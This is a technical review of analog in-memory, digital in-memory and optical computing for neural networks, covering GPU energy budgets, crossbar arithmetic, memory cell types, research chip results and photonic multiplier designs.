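# Analog, In-Memory and Optical Computing for Neural Networks: Prospects to 2040

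## What neural network chips compute and where their energy goes

Analog in-memory, digital in-memory and optical computing are three ways to build chips for neural networks, the programs behind modern artificial intelligence. Today's AI chips store a network's numbers in one place and do the arithmetic in another, and moving numbers between the two can take much of their energy. The alternatives do the arithmetic inside the memory, or use a physical process such as electric currents adding up in a wire or light passing through a filter. Engineers have worked on these ideas for decades without displacing the graphics processor (GPU), the digital chip that still earns roughly 80% of AI-accelerator revenue, according to Patel and Singh's *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). How much energy the alternatives could save depends on where a GPU's energy goes, which varies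 widely with the task.

### Layers, weights and number formats

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of learned numbers, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. The learned numbers are the weights, and they stay fixed while the network is in use. The numbers flowing through are the activations, which change with every input. In symbols, output $i$ of a layer is

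$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $x$ is the list of incoming activations and $W$ the matrix of weights. Each term in the sum takes one multiplication and one addition to a running total. Engineers call the pair a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, and chip makers usually count it as two operations.

A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has about 67 million weights and needs one MAC for each. By the same rule of thumb, a language model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 70 billion MACs, or 140 billion operations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. This count leaves out multiplications that involve no weights, such as those in attention, the step in which the model compares activations from the current token with activations from earlier ones. *Memory Is All You Need* (Wolters, Yang and colleagues, 2024) puts attention at under 5% of the computation in GPT-3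 with a text of 2,048 tokens, though its share grows as texts get longer.

The chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits, which for years was usually 16. The 16-bit bfloat16 format has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent that sets the scale, and seven for the digits. Eight-bit formats reduce both the range and the number of digits. A 4-bit floating-point number has a sign and only eight possible magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), so each small block of neighbouring numbers shares a scale factor that stretches or shrinks these values to fit the block.

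Narrower number formats save memory, data traffic and arithmetic energy. Patel and Singh describe methods that reduce weights to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. Activations are harder to reduce because, in models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, a few channels carry activations around a hundred times larger than is typical. Plain 8-bit rounding then damages the output unless software treats those channels separately.

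### From memory to multiplier and back

NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU, stores weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. To use a weight, the processor reads it into the L2 cache, a large on-chip memory that all the processing blocks share. The weight may also have to cross the link between the B200's two side-by-side pieces of silicon. From the L2 it travels to a processing block, which holds it in a small local memory next to a tensor core, the circuit that does MACs in bulk. The tensor core multiplies the weight by an activation and adds the product to a running sum in a nearby accumulator. Once the sum is complete, the block reads it out and sends it back towards HBM as a new activation. The chip overwrites the local copy of the weight instead of sending it back.

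Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, price these steps for the A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, with constants from published microbenchmarks. For a 16-bit weight (two bytes) their figures work out as follows:

- about 210 picojoules to fetch it from HBM
- 75 picojoules to read it from the L2 cache
- 25 picojoules to read it from local memory
- 1.4 picojoules for the MAC itself.

Moving a weight all the way from memory to the arithmetic unit for a single use takes around 220 times as much energy as the multiplication. Patel and Singh repeat the better-known claim of a gap of about three orders of magnitude, which is based on older, 45-nanometre-class technology with memory outside the package. Arithmetic now takes so little energy partly because of the tensor core. The A100's general-purpose vector units use about 13 picojoules for an operation that takes a tensor core 0.7.

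Moving a bit takes a lot of energy because the chip must charge or discharge a wire, and the energy rises with the wire's length. The energy model in *RPU* (2026), which proposes a processor for language models, breaks down the energy used inside HBM. Opening a row of memory cells takes 0.18 picojoules per bit, and the interface to the processor takes 0.25. Wires account for the rest, at 0.2 picojoules per bit for each millimetre across the memory die and 0.148 for each layer of the stack that the bit passes through. The reported total for HBM3E, the type of memory in the B200, is 3.44 picojoules per bit, so in this model wires use roughly seven eighths of the energy.

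Other published figures for HBM are much higher. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, measured memory power on three NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The memory drew an average of 248 watts, or 35% of the GPU's power budget, while reading 4.52 terabytes per second, which is about 6.9 picojoules per bit. Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, use 11.7 picojoules per bit for the H100, and the A100 figure above is equivalent to 13.1. Much of the disagreement is probably about what to count as memory energy. Karfakis and colleagues assign only 4.6 of their 13.1 picojoules to the memory and 8.5 to overhead on the processor. The higher figures seem fairer for judging a chip whose weights never move, because such a chip would avoid that overhead too. Newer memory may not help much, since Olgun and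 colleagues' model puts HBM4, the next generation, at 6.2 to 6.7 picojoules per bit.

All of this assumes that the chip uses each weight once per trip. Often it uses it thousands of times. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, measured a B200 multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices of 8-bit numbers, a job in which every number takes part in 8,192 MACs. Here data movement made up only 17.9% of the energy:

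- 3.8% for reading HBM
- 8.0% for reading the L2 cache
- 3.1% for crossing between the two dies
- 3.0% for receiving data at the processing blocks.

The other terms in the energy model, which cover tensor-core operations, other instructions and constant background power, made up the remaining 82%. Whether data movement dominates a workload's energy use therefore depends on how often the chip reuses a weight after fetching it.

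Energy use also limits speed. A large multiplication pushes the B200 to its power cap of about 1,000 watts, and the chip then slows its clock to stay under the cap. Liu and colleagues rewrote the multiplication to move less data. Their version took 0.6% more clock cycles than NVIDIA's best version but used 5.6% less energy, and it finished about 5% sooner.

### Prefill, decode and batching

A language model answers a request in two phases, which reuse its weights very differently. In the first, prefill, the model processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the chip can fetch a weight and apply it to hundreds or thousands of tokens before moving on. Arithmetic is therefore the limit, as in the large matrix multiplication above.

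In decode the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the one before. For a single user, the chip has to read every weight from HBM, use each for one MAC, and then start again for the next token. It must also reread the key-value cache, a stored record of earlier tokens that attention consults at every step. Ignoring the cache for a moment, this gives a simple upper bound:

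$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{size of the weights}}$$

Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The B200 reads 8 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. If it must read every weight for each token, it can generate at most 57 tokens per second. At that rate the tensor cores do about 8 trillion operations per second, well under 1% of their capacity, so faster multipliers would not raise the bound. Storing the weights in 4 bits would raise it to about 229 tokens per second.

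Energy use is just as lopsided. With Vartziotis and colleagues' H100 figures (0.52 picojoules per 16-bit operation, plus the 11.7 picojoules per bit for memory), reading the 140 gigabytes takes about 13 joules per token, while the arithmetic takes about 0.07 joules.

Operators get around this by batching, or decoding for many users together so that one read of the weights serves all of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the A100's ratio of peak arithmetic to memory bandwidth as 156 operations per byte. Each user adds two operations per 16-bit weight, or one per byte, so the A100 needs a batch of about 156 to keep its tensor cores busy. The B200 needs about 280. The H100 figures above imply that memory access and arithmetic use the same amount of energy at a batch of about 180.

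Small batches also waste arithmetic, because tensor cores work on blocks of fixed size and fill any empty places with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 decoding with an 8-billion-weight model issued up to 64 times as many matrix operations as necessary. This padding and the local memory traffic it causes accounted for up to 20.5% of the energy, excluding static power.

The key-value cache limits how far batching can go, since every user has a separate one. Patel and Singh put its size for Llama 3 70B at 1.3 gigabytes with 4,096 tokens of text and 42.9 gigabytes with 128,000. A batch of 280 users with 4,096 tokens each would add over 360 gigabytes, which is more than twice the size of the weights and more than one B200 can hold. Attention during decode stays limited by memory at any batch size.

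The bound also needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion per token. When serving a single user, the chip reads only the weights each token uses, but in a large batch, different tokens use different parts of the network, so the chip has to read most of the model.

### Operations per watt

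The usual measure of efficiency is TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second per watt. A watt is a joule per second, so the seconds cancel and 1 TOPS/W is one operation per picojoule. The energy per operation in femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) is therefore 1,000 divided by the TOPS/W figure. A chip at 10 TOPS/W uses 100 femtojoules per operation and 200 per MAC, which counts as two operations.

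The table below gives peak figures for one B200, from NVIDIA's specification of its eight-GPU HGX B200 board. The figures are dense, meaning that the chip does every multiplication. NVIDIA also advertises sparse figures, often twice as high, which apply when half the weights in each small group are zero and the chip skips them. The specification's 8- and 16-bit figures are sparse, so the table halves them. The halved figures match the per-GPU numbers from Tom's Hardware. The efficiency columns assume the 1,000-watt cap.

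| Number format | Dense peak (trillion operations/s) | TOPS/W | Femtojoules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,250 | 2.25 | 444 |
| 8-bit | 4,500 | 4.5 | 222 |
| 4-bit | 9,000 | 9 | 111 |

Chips are less efficient on real workloads than these peak figures. Liu and colleagues' 8-bit multiplication used 403 millijoules for 1.1 trillion operations with NVIDIA's own software, or 367 femtojoules per operation. That is 2.7 TOPS/W, about 60% of the figure in the table, mainly because the power cap limits the clock speed. Decoding for a single user is far less efficient, at roughly 94,000 femtojoules per operation, or 0.01 TOPS/W, by the H100 estimate above. A TOPS/W figure means little without the workload and a list of the parts whose power it includes, and developers of new hardware often quote it for the multiplying array alone.

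The digital target also moves every year. Dividing NVIDIA's totals for an installation of 40,000 Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell, gives 4,000 trillion operations per second per chip at 16 bits, 17,500 at 8 bits and 35,000 at 4 bits. (The same specification implies 50,000 for 4-bit inference, but that figure probably counts sparsity. ServeTheHome has published NVIDIA slides from the Hot Chips 2026 conference that promote sparse 4-bit inference on Rubin.)

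### Three proposals, and an earlier attempt

Analog in-memory computing stores each weight as a physical property of a memory cell, such as its electrical conductance. Activations enter along the rows of the array, and the current collected on each column represents a sum. The weights stay in place and the array multiplies the activations by a whole weight matrix in one step, but the result is noisy, and converters must translate between digital and analog signals at the array's edges.

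Digital in-memory computing puts ordinary digital multipliers inside the memory array or right beside it. The results stay exact, and most of the energy saving comes from shorter wires.

Optical computing represents activations as light and weights as components that dim or redirect it, so the multiplication happens as the light passes through them. McMahon's *The physics of optical computing* (2023) argues for the approach based on properties such as bandwidth (around 500 terahertz, against 5 gigahertz for electronics) and parallelism, and gives little weight to the speed of light.

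Researchers tried to build optical neural networks in the 1980s, but the effort "fizzled", as McMahon puts it. Digital electronics was improving faster than any rival technology, and interest in neural networks faded in the 1990s. He thinks a new attempt is reasonable because neural networks are now very important, heat and energy use limit electronic chips, and thirty years of work on cameras and fibre-optic communication have made optical components far better. He also warns that it is hard to get more than about 10 bits of effective precision from any analog computer, optical or electronic.

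## Multiplying inside an electronic memory array

An analog in-memory chip does most of its arithmetic in crossbars, which are grids of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory cell at every crossing. A crossbar switches on many rows of cells together, and the resulting currents or charges add up to the sums that a neural network layer needs. An ordinary memory instead switches on one row at a time and sends the bits elsewhere for processing.

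### The crossbar step by step

In the simplest version each cell acts as a resistor, and its conductance (the inverse of resistance) stands for one weight. A multiplication then takes five steps, as de Lima, Dietrich and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient In-Memory Acceleration of Sparse Block Diagonal LLMs*, set them out:

1. Digital-to-analog converters (DACs) turn the activations into voltages, one for each row wire.
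2. Every cell passes a current equal to its row's voltage times its own conductance, which is Ohm's law.
3. The currents from all the cells in a column flow into the same wire, where they add.
4. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the end of the column turns the total into a digital number.
5. Digital circuits combine the numbers from several arrays.

In symbols, the current on column $i$ is

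$$I_i = \sum_j G_{ji}\, V_j$$

where $V_j$ is the voltage on row $j$ and $G_{ji}$ the conductance of the cell where that row meets the column. This has the same form as the formula for a network layer. A two-by-two array makes a small example:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.1 volts | 10 microsiemens | 20 microsiemens |
| Row 2, at 0.2 volts | 30 microsiemens | 5 microsiemens |
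| Total current | 7 microamps | 3 microamps |

The first row adds 1 microamp to column 1 and 2 microamps to column 2. The second row adds 6 and 1.

These four cells do four MACs at once. An array of 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 in the same step and needs converters only along its edges. The high number of MACs per converter is the main attraction of the design, though ADCs are so large that several columns often have to share one and be read in turn.

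The physical multiplication uses some energy. In the example, the 30-microsiemens cell dissipates 1.2 microwatts while its voltage is on, or 120 femtojoules over 100 nanoseconds. That is already about a quarter of the energy a B200 uses for a whole 8-bit MAC at its peak rating, so low conductances and short pulses matter.

Many chips encode the activations in time instead of voltage. Two IBM research chips, described below, apply a fixed voltage to each row and vary how long it stays on, so a larger activation lets more charge through. One feeds each column's current to an oscillator and counts the cycles. The other collects the charge on a capacitor.

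### Signs, slices and tiles

Many weights are negative, but a conductance cannot be, so designers usually give each weight two cells and subtract one current from the other. If the two columns in the example form such a pair, the weights become 10 − 20 = −10 and 30 − 5 = 25, and the output is 7 − 3 = 4 microamps.

Negative activations need something similar. The IBM chip described in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) can handle them in one pass by reversing the voltage on a row. It can also use four passes, one for each combination of signs, and always read the cells in the same direction. Four passes take about four times as long but give more accurate results, because the cells do not conduct equally well in both directions.

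Cells also tend to hold fewer bits than a weight has. Bit-slicing gets around this by splitting each number into pieces, multiplying the pieces separately and recombining the results digitally. Chen, Chen and Verma (2026), in *IMC-CLINIC*, split 8-bit weights and activations into high and low halves of four bits each, which gives

$$p = 2^8\, p_{HH} + 2^4\,(p_{HL} + p_{LH}) + p_{LL}$$

For example, 179 is 11 × 16 + 3, and 45 is 2 × 16 + 13. The four partial products are 22, 143, 6 and 39, and 22 × 256 + (143 + 6) × 16 + 39 = 8,055, which is 179 × 45. If a design slices the activations into single bits, each row is either on or off, so the DAC becomes trivial, but the array has to run once per bit.

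Every extra pair of slices needs its own analog-to-digital conversion, so higher precision takes more energy. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) reports results at two precisions for a single 65-nanometre macro (an array together with its converters and control circuits). The macro reaches 1,023 TOPS/W with 1-bit inputs, 2-bit weights and 1-bit outputs, but 8.4 TOPS/W with 7-bit inputs, 4-bit weights and 7-bit outputs. Each MAC in the more precise setting contains 14 times as many one-bit products, which explains part of this roughly 122-fold drop. The remaining factor of almost nine is probably due mostly to the finer conversions.

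Slicing the weights down to one bit per cell also limits how many rows can be switched on at once. Le Gallo and colleagues note that such designs are accurate but can switch on only a few rows at a time, sometimes as few as four, because an error in the most significant bits distorts the result so much. Designs that store a whole weight as an analog level have run up to 512 rows at once, with noisier results.

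A layer of a large language model is also far bigger than any single array. A layer with $d_{in}$ inputs and $d_{out}$ outputs, on arrays with $h$ rows and $w$ columns, needs

$$\left\lceil \frac{d_{in}}{h} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{d_{out}}{w} \right\rceil$$

arrays (the brackets mean rounding up), assuming one column per output. An 8,192-by-8,192 layer on 256-by-256 arrays takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them, or sixteen of IBM's 64-core chips. Each output then arrives as 32 partial sums, which the chips must convert and add digitally.

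Larger arrays would require fewer conversions, but each would need a finer converter. Chen and colleagues explain that the typical size of a sum grows only with the square root of the number of rows, while the largest possible sum grows in direct proportion to the number of rows. Going from 256 rows to 1,024 therefore halves the share of the converter's range that ordinary signals use.

### Five kinds of memory cell

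Flash is the oldest option. A flash cell is a transistor with an extra, insulated gate. The charge trapped on that gate sets how well the transistor conducts, and it stays there for years without power. *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems* describes a processor the company Mythic presented in 2020, which uses flash cells as adjustable resistors and holds up to 80 million weights on one 40-nanometre chip. Flash writes slowly and wears out, so it suits weights that seldom change. It is also hard to build at 28 nanometres and below, which *A Comparative Study of Digital Memristor-Based Processing-In-Memory* (2026) attributes to the high temperatures and extra patterning steps it needs. This is a handicap because the digital circuits around the array would benefit from a newer process.

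Phase-change memory (PCM) uses a material that conducts well as a crystal and badly as a glass. In IBM's 64-core chip, a pulse of 700 microamps for 125 nanoseconds melts a small volume, which cools into glass. A weaker pulse of 125 microamps for 250 nanoseconds crystallises it. To set a conductance between these two states, the chip sends a pulse, reads the cell, adjusts the next pulse and repeats, up to 30 times. This can take about 27 microseconds per cell, whereas a core multiplies by all of its 65,536 weights in 0.13 to 0.5 microseconds, depending on the read mode. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) conclude that a PCM system must load every weight before it starts computing, because writing is slow and uses a lot of power, and the cells wear out.

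Resistive memory (RRAM) is a thin insulating layer, often hafnium oxide, between two metal electrodes. As Ielmini and Pedretti (2025) explain in *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)*, an initial controlled breakdown creates a conducting filament through the oxide. A voltage in one direction then opens a gap in the filament, and a voltage in the other closes it. Limiting the current while the gap closes sets the final resistance, so one cell can hold several levels. Ielmini and Pedretti put the ratio between the highest and lowest resistance at about 100 for oxide cells, while *A Comparative Study of Digital Memristor-Based Processing-In-Memory* puts it nearer 10. Resistive cells take less energy to write than PCM but vary more from cell to cell and from one write to the next.

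The main research chip of this type is NeuRRAM, which has 48 cores of 65,536 devices each, according to *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing*. Forecast performance is much higher than NeuRRAM's. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) projects 1 to 10 femtojoules per MAC, equivalent to 200 to 2,000 TOPS/W, but notes that this projection is not based on measurements of a fabricated system.

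SRAM, the fast memory used in processor caches, holds one bit per cell and can sum charge instead of current. Each cell multiplies its stored bit by an activation bit, and the result leaves a small metal capacitor either charged or empty. The circuit then connects all the capacitors in a column, and their voltages settle at the average. If three of four equal capacitors are at 0.8 volts and the fourth is at zero, the result is 0.6 volts. The capacitance depends on printed geometry, which factories control very well, so Chen and colleagues regard the converter, rather than noise in the array, as the main limit on precision.

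SRAM takes up a lot of chip area. The cell in *NAND-Net*, with eight transistors and a capacitor, takes up 1.5 times the area of a standard SRAM cell. Le Gallo and colleagues estimate that existing SRAM designs of this kind cannot hold more than 10 megabytes of weights at a reasonable chip area. SRAM also loses its contents when the power goes off.

Gain cells fall between SRAM and the dense memory used in computers (DRAM). Charge on the gate of one transistor controls the current through the cell, so reading does not drain the charge, but the charge leaks and needs refreshing. *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) puts their density at two to three times that of SRAM. *Perspective* (2026), a paper on searchable memories, describes them as fast to write, with effectively unlimited endurance, which would suit constantly changing data such as the key-value cache. Gain cells can also store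 more than one bit. Ding, Di and colleagues, in *From device non-idealities to computation accuracy*, cite a design that stores four bits in a cell of three transistors and a capacitor.

| Cell | Bits per cell | Density | Writing time | Endurance (writes) | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | Several | High, but hard to shrink below 28 nm | Microseconds or longer | 10⁴–10⁵ | Established memory; analog chips on sale |
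| Phase-change | About 3; up to 4 with two devices | About 16 times SRAM | 50–250 ns per pulse; up to 27 µs with checking | 10⁸–10⁹ | Large research chips |
| Resistive | Several, with more variation | Up to twice DRAM in one layer | Pulses similar to phase-change | About 10⁶ | Memory on sale; research chips for computing |
| SRAM with capacitor | 1 | About two thirds of SRAM | A nanosecond or less | 10¹⁵ or more | Ordinary manufacturing; research arrays and young companies |
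| Gain cell | 1 to 4 | 2–3 times SRAM | Close to SRAM | Effectively unlimited | Research |

Some of these entries are uncertain. The density of phase-change memory comes from *3D MPSoC with On-Chip Cache Support* (2025), which relies on data for 45-nanometre cells. For resistive memory, *Towards Memory Specialization* forecasts up to ten times the density of HBM4 if manufacturers stack 64 layers of cells, but this covers only memory, without any circuits for computing. Endurance is just as uncertain. *Pr1–x Ca x MnO3‑Based Memristive Heterostructures* reports about a million writes for commercial resistive memory and laboratory claims of up to 10¹⁵. It explains that the laboratory figures come from single devices, while the commercial figure has to hold for a complete block of memory.

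A sixth candidate, magnetic memory (MRAM), survives more than 10¹² writes. But each cell holds only one bit, and its two states differ in resistance by a factor of just two or three, which makes analog sums hard to read.

### What the research chips achieved

The best-known efficiency figures differ a lot in what they cover:

| Hardware | Precision | TOPS/W | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 64-core chip, four-pass mode | 8-bit inputs and outputs, weights worth 3–4 bits | 2.48 | Whole chip, matrix multiplication only |
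| IBM 64-core chip, one-pass mode | 8-bit inputs and outputs, less accurate sums | 9.76 | Whole chip, matrix multiplication only |
| IBM speech chip | 8-bit inputs and outputs, analog weights | 12.4 | Best of five chips, without digital processing |
| IBM speech system | As above | 6.9 | Five chips plus estimated digital circuits |
| 28 nm SRAM-capacitor design | 1 bit | 8,161 | One array |
| 28 nm SRAM-capacitor design | 8 bits | 128 | Calculated from the 1-bit figure |

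IBM's 64-core chip measures 12 by 12 millimetres and is made in a 14-nanometre process. Each core is a 256-by-256 crossbar with four phase-change devices per weight and an ADC for every output, and the chip also has digital circuits for the steps between multiplications. It holds 4.2 million weights at three to four bits each, or roughly two megabytes over 144 square millimetres, so the density of the bare cells is a poor guide to the density of a working chip. Le Gallo and colleagues list higher density among the improvements that such chips need to compete with digital ones.

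The chip correctly classified 92.81% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, almost matching the 93.67% that the same network achieved in software. The group had trained the network with simulated noise, and an external board carried activations from one layer to the next. The group reported accuracy only for the four-pass mode, but the efficiency usually quoted for this chip, 9.76 TOPS/W, is for the one-pass mode. The four-pass mode reaches 2.48 TOPS/W, close to the 2.7 TOPS/W that Liu and colleagues measured on a B200, although the B200 benefits from a much newer process.

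Efficiency falls further once the chip runs a complete layer. One step of an LSTM (an older type of network for sequences) used 5.24 microjoules, including the digital processing. The network, including its final layer, has 4.08 million weights, so the step involved at most 8.2 million operations. Efficiency was therefore no more than 1.6 TOPS/W. Le Gallo and colleagues expect to gain some speed by replacing the chip's 16-bit floating-point circuits with simpler integer ones.

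IBM's speech chip is larger but omits more of the circuitry a full system needs. It has 34 tiles, each with 512 by 2,048 phase-change devices, and can pass results from tile to tile as pulse lengths without converting them to digital numbers. Ambrogio and colleagues used it to run a speech-transcription network of 45 million weights, which took five chips and over 140 million devices. They ran the chips one at a time, putting all the test recordings through the first, saving the outputs, feeding those to the second, and so on. Because the chips have no digital processors, a separate computer did the remaining steps, about 1% of the operations.

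The system got 9.26% of words wrong, compared with 7.45% in software. Under the benchmark's rules, the limit for matching the software was 8.38%. That is a decent result for weights taken directly from the benchmark without retraining. A single tile reached an energy efficiency of 20 TOPS/W, and the best of the five chips reached 12.4. Including the less well-filled chips and an estimate for the missing digital circuits lowered the figure to 6.9. Ambrogio and colleagues still calculated a 14-fold advantage over the most efficient system submitted to the benchmark, though part of that advantage depends on digital circuits that existed only in simulation.

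The 128 TOPS/W figure needs the most care because it was calculated from the efficiency of one-bit operations. Chen and colleagues, who work at Princeton University and at EnCharge AI, a company developing this kind of hardware, cite it for a 28-nanometre SRAM-capacitor macro from 2024 and compare it with 5 TOPS/W for a digital multiplier. The macro's reported efficiency was 8,161 TOPS/W for one-bit operations, which they divided by 64 because an 8-bit MAC contains 8 × 8 = 64 one-bit products. An earlier design from the same Princeton laboratory, which Lee, Valavi and colleagues (2021) described in *Fully Row/Column-Parallel In-memory Computing SRAM Macro*, reached 5,796 TOPS/W for one-bit operations, which would be about 91 TOPS/W at 8 bits.

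The 128 TOPS/W figure describes one array, and no chip has run a network at that efficiency. The comparison is fair in some ways, since both circuits ran at 0.8 volts in 28-nanometre technology, and the 25-fold gap is large enough that the array would still lead after considerable correction. But the digital figure is for an isolated multiplier published in 2018, and a complete B200, including its memory, already has a peak rating of 4.5 TOPS/W at 8 bits. Chen and colleagues also accept that a large language model will not fit in such arrays, so the chip would have to keep loading new weights from outside. The array would then still save energy on arithmetic but lose much of the saving on data movement, which was the original reason for computing in memory.

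### Keeping the arithmetic digital

Digital in-memory computing multiplies inside the array but adds the products digitally rather than in analog. *Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?* (Sun, Houshmand and Verhelst, 2024) describes the usual layout, in which a few SRAM cells share a logic gate that multiplies one stored bit by one bit of the activation. A tree of digital adders sums the products from all the rows, and an accumulator combines the totals as further activation bits arrive.

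The adders take up a lot of room. By the formula in Sun and colleagues' model, a tree for 256 inputs and 4-bit weights needs 1,267 one-bit adders for each output, whereas an analog array uses a wire and a converter. The extra logic also lowers peak energy efficiency. In exchange, the design needs no DACs or ADCs, gives exact results and keeps the wires short. Its area and energy grow in proportion to the number of bits, whereas the energy of an ADC rises much faster at high resolution.

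Sun and colleagues note that most published figures for analog and digital designs are peaks for a single macro, which unrealistically assume that all of it is always in use. Their model instead estimates performance on whole workloads. Digital designs generally fit more computation into a given area. Large analog arrays can use less energy on layers that fill them, but small digital arrays do better on layers where each output depends on only a few inputs, because these would leave most of a large analog array idle. Language models consist mainly of large, dense matrices, so by this criterion analog arrays suit them better, provided the models can tolerate the errors.

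Digital arrays can also move to newer manufacturing processes fairly easily. *Binary-Weighted Neural Networks Using FeRAM Array for Low-Power AI Computing* lists a 5-nanometre digital macro that reaches up to 254 TOPS/W. That figure is again a peak for one array, and it can't be compared directly with the figure for the 28-nanometre analog design because the manufacturing processes differ. The 5-nanometre macro uses twelve transistors per cell, twice as many as standard SRAM, which lets it write new weights while still multiplying by the old ones. For a model too large to fit on the chip, this could reduce the delay from loading weights, but not the energy used to load them.

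## Multiplying a matrix with light

An optical multiplier computes the same sums as an electronic crossbar, but with beams of light instead of currents. The brightness of each beam represents an activation. The beam passes through a modulator, which transmits a chosen fraction of the light, and this fraction is the weight. The beams then fall on one photodetector, which adds the products by producing a current proportional to the total light it receives. If beams of 0.8 and 0.5 milliwatts pass through modulators that transmit 50% and 20%, the detector receives 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 milliwatts.

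Brightness cannot be negative, so signed numbers need an extra step. Incoherent designs, which use only brightness, send light to two detectors and subtract one current from the other, much as electronic crossbars subtract columns. Coherent designs use the height of the light wave to represent the size of a number and a delay of half a wavelength to make it negative. Waves reinforce each other when they meet in step and cancel when they meet out of step.

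A coherent design therefore has to hold its path lengths steady to a small fraction of a wavelength, well under a thousandth of a millimetre. The Microsoft paper *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) explains that incoherent paths only have to match on the scale of one signal cycle. At 2 gigahertz, a cycle is 15 centimetres long.

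### Meshes, rings, crossbars and free space

A Mach-Zehnder interferometer splits a beam into two arms, delays one of them, and recombines them at a pair of outputs. If the delay shifts the wave by an angle $\varphi$, an input of power $P$ divides as

$$P_1 = P\cos^2(\varphi/2), \qquad P_2 = P\sin^2(\varphi/2)$$

At 60 degrees, 75% of the light leaves by one output and 25% by the other. Subtracting the two gives $P\cos\varphi$, which can take any value from $-P$ to $P$, so one interferometer can serve as a signed weight.

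A mesh goes further and connects many interferometers so that each mixes two neighbouring beams. For $N$ beams it needs $N(N-1)/2$ of them. An ideal mesh loses no light, so it can only perform multiplications that preserve the total power. For any other matrix, a computer first has to factorise the weights as

$$W = U\,\Sigma\,V$$

Two meshes then apply $U$ and $V$, and a column of $N$ attenuators between them applies $\Sigma$. Together they have $N^2$ adjustable elements, the same as the number of weights.

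The factorisation is a drawback because changing one weight can mean resetting most of the chip. *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (Ning, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is especially awkward for attention, where both matrices change with every token. Losses also build up because light crosses about $2N$ interferometers in a row, or 128 for a 64-by-64 matrix. If each interferometer lost 0.1 decibels (2.3% of the light), about 95% of the light would be lost in total.

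The best-known early mesh, from 2017, recognised spoken vowels. Yichen Shen, lead author of the paper describing it, founded the company Lightelligence the same year, but his engineers later abandoned coherent designs. Lightelligence's *Nature Publishes Xizhi Technology's Optoelectronic Hybrid Computing Achievement* (2026) attributes the change to the better precision control, flexibility and noise resistance of non-coherent designs.

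Microrings take up much less room. A microring is a loop of waveguide, around a hundredth of a millimetre across, that sits beside a straight waveguide. Light enters the loop only if a whole number of wavelengths fits around it. Warming the ring shifts the wavelength that fits, so a controller can choose how much of one colour the ring takes out of the straight waveguide. A microring weight bank has a row of rings, each tuned to a different colour, and each colour carries a different activation. One detector collects the light that the rings remove and another collects the rest. The difference between the two detector signals is the signed, weighted sum of the activations.

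Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* that the sensitivity that makes rings adjustable also makes them vulnerable to stray heat. *Green Light* (2026), a design study of microring accelerators for language-model-style networks, found that the fastest layout did not have the lowest carbon footprint when emissions from making the chips were included.

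An optical crossbar looks more like its electronic counterpart. Light comes in along the rows, and at each crossing a modulator passes a set fraction into a column that ends at a detector. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (2026) describes one that Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues built in Heidelberg, with nine inputs and three outputs. New activations can arrive every nanosecond, but changing all the weights takes 62 milliseconds, mostly because the control electronics are slow. Other crossbars store weights in phase-change cells, which are as slow to write and as prone to wear as those in electronic arrays.

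Free-space systems send light through lenses rather than across a chip. In Microsoft's machine, each tiny light-emitting diode (microLED) in a row represents one activation. A lens spreads the light from each diode along one row of a spatial light modulator, a panel of pixels like those in a projector, and the pixels dim the light according to the weights. A second set of lenses gathers the light from each column onto a detector. Because the light can spread in three dimensions, the matrix can be much larger than on a flat chip. However, the panel is slow to update. McMahon gives the update time of liquid-crystal modulators as milliseconds, so the weights have to stay in place for a long time.

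### Several colours at once

Beams of different colours can share a waveguide without disturbing one another, as they do in fibre-optic networks. In a microring bank, each colour carries a separate activation. Colours can also carry separate input vectors through one set of weights, after which a filter sends each colour to its own detector. This technique, called wavelength multiplexing, runs a batch through the array in a single pass. The colours often come from a frequency comb, which produces many evenly spaced wavelengths from one laser.

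*Spatial‐Wavelength Multiplexing Error‐Controlled Photonic Analog Computing System* describes a small example from signal processing. One ring decoded a single signal at 32 billion operations per second, then five signals of different colours at a combined 125 billion, with no increase in the chip's power. In theory, 109 such signals would fit into the main telecommunications band.

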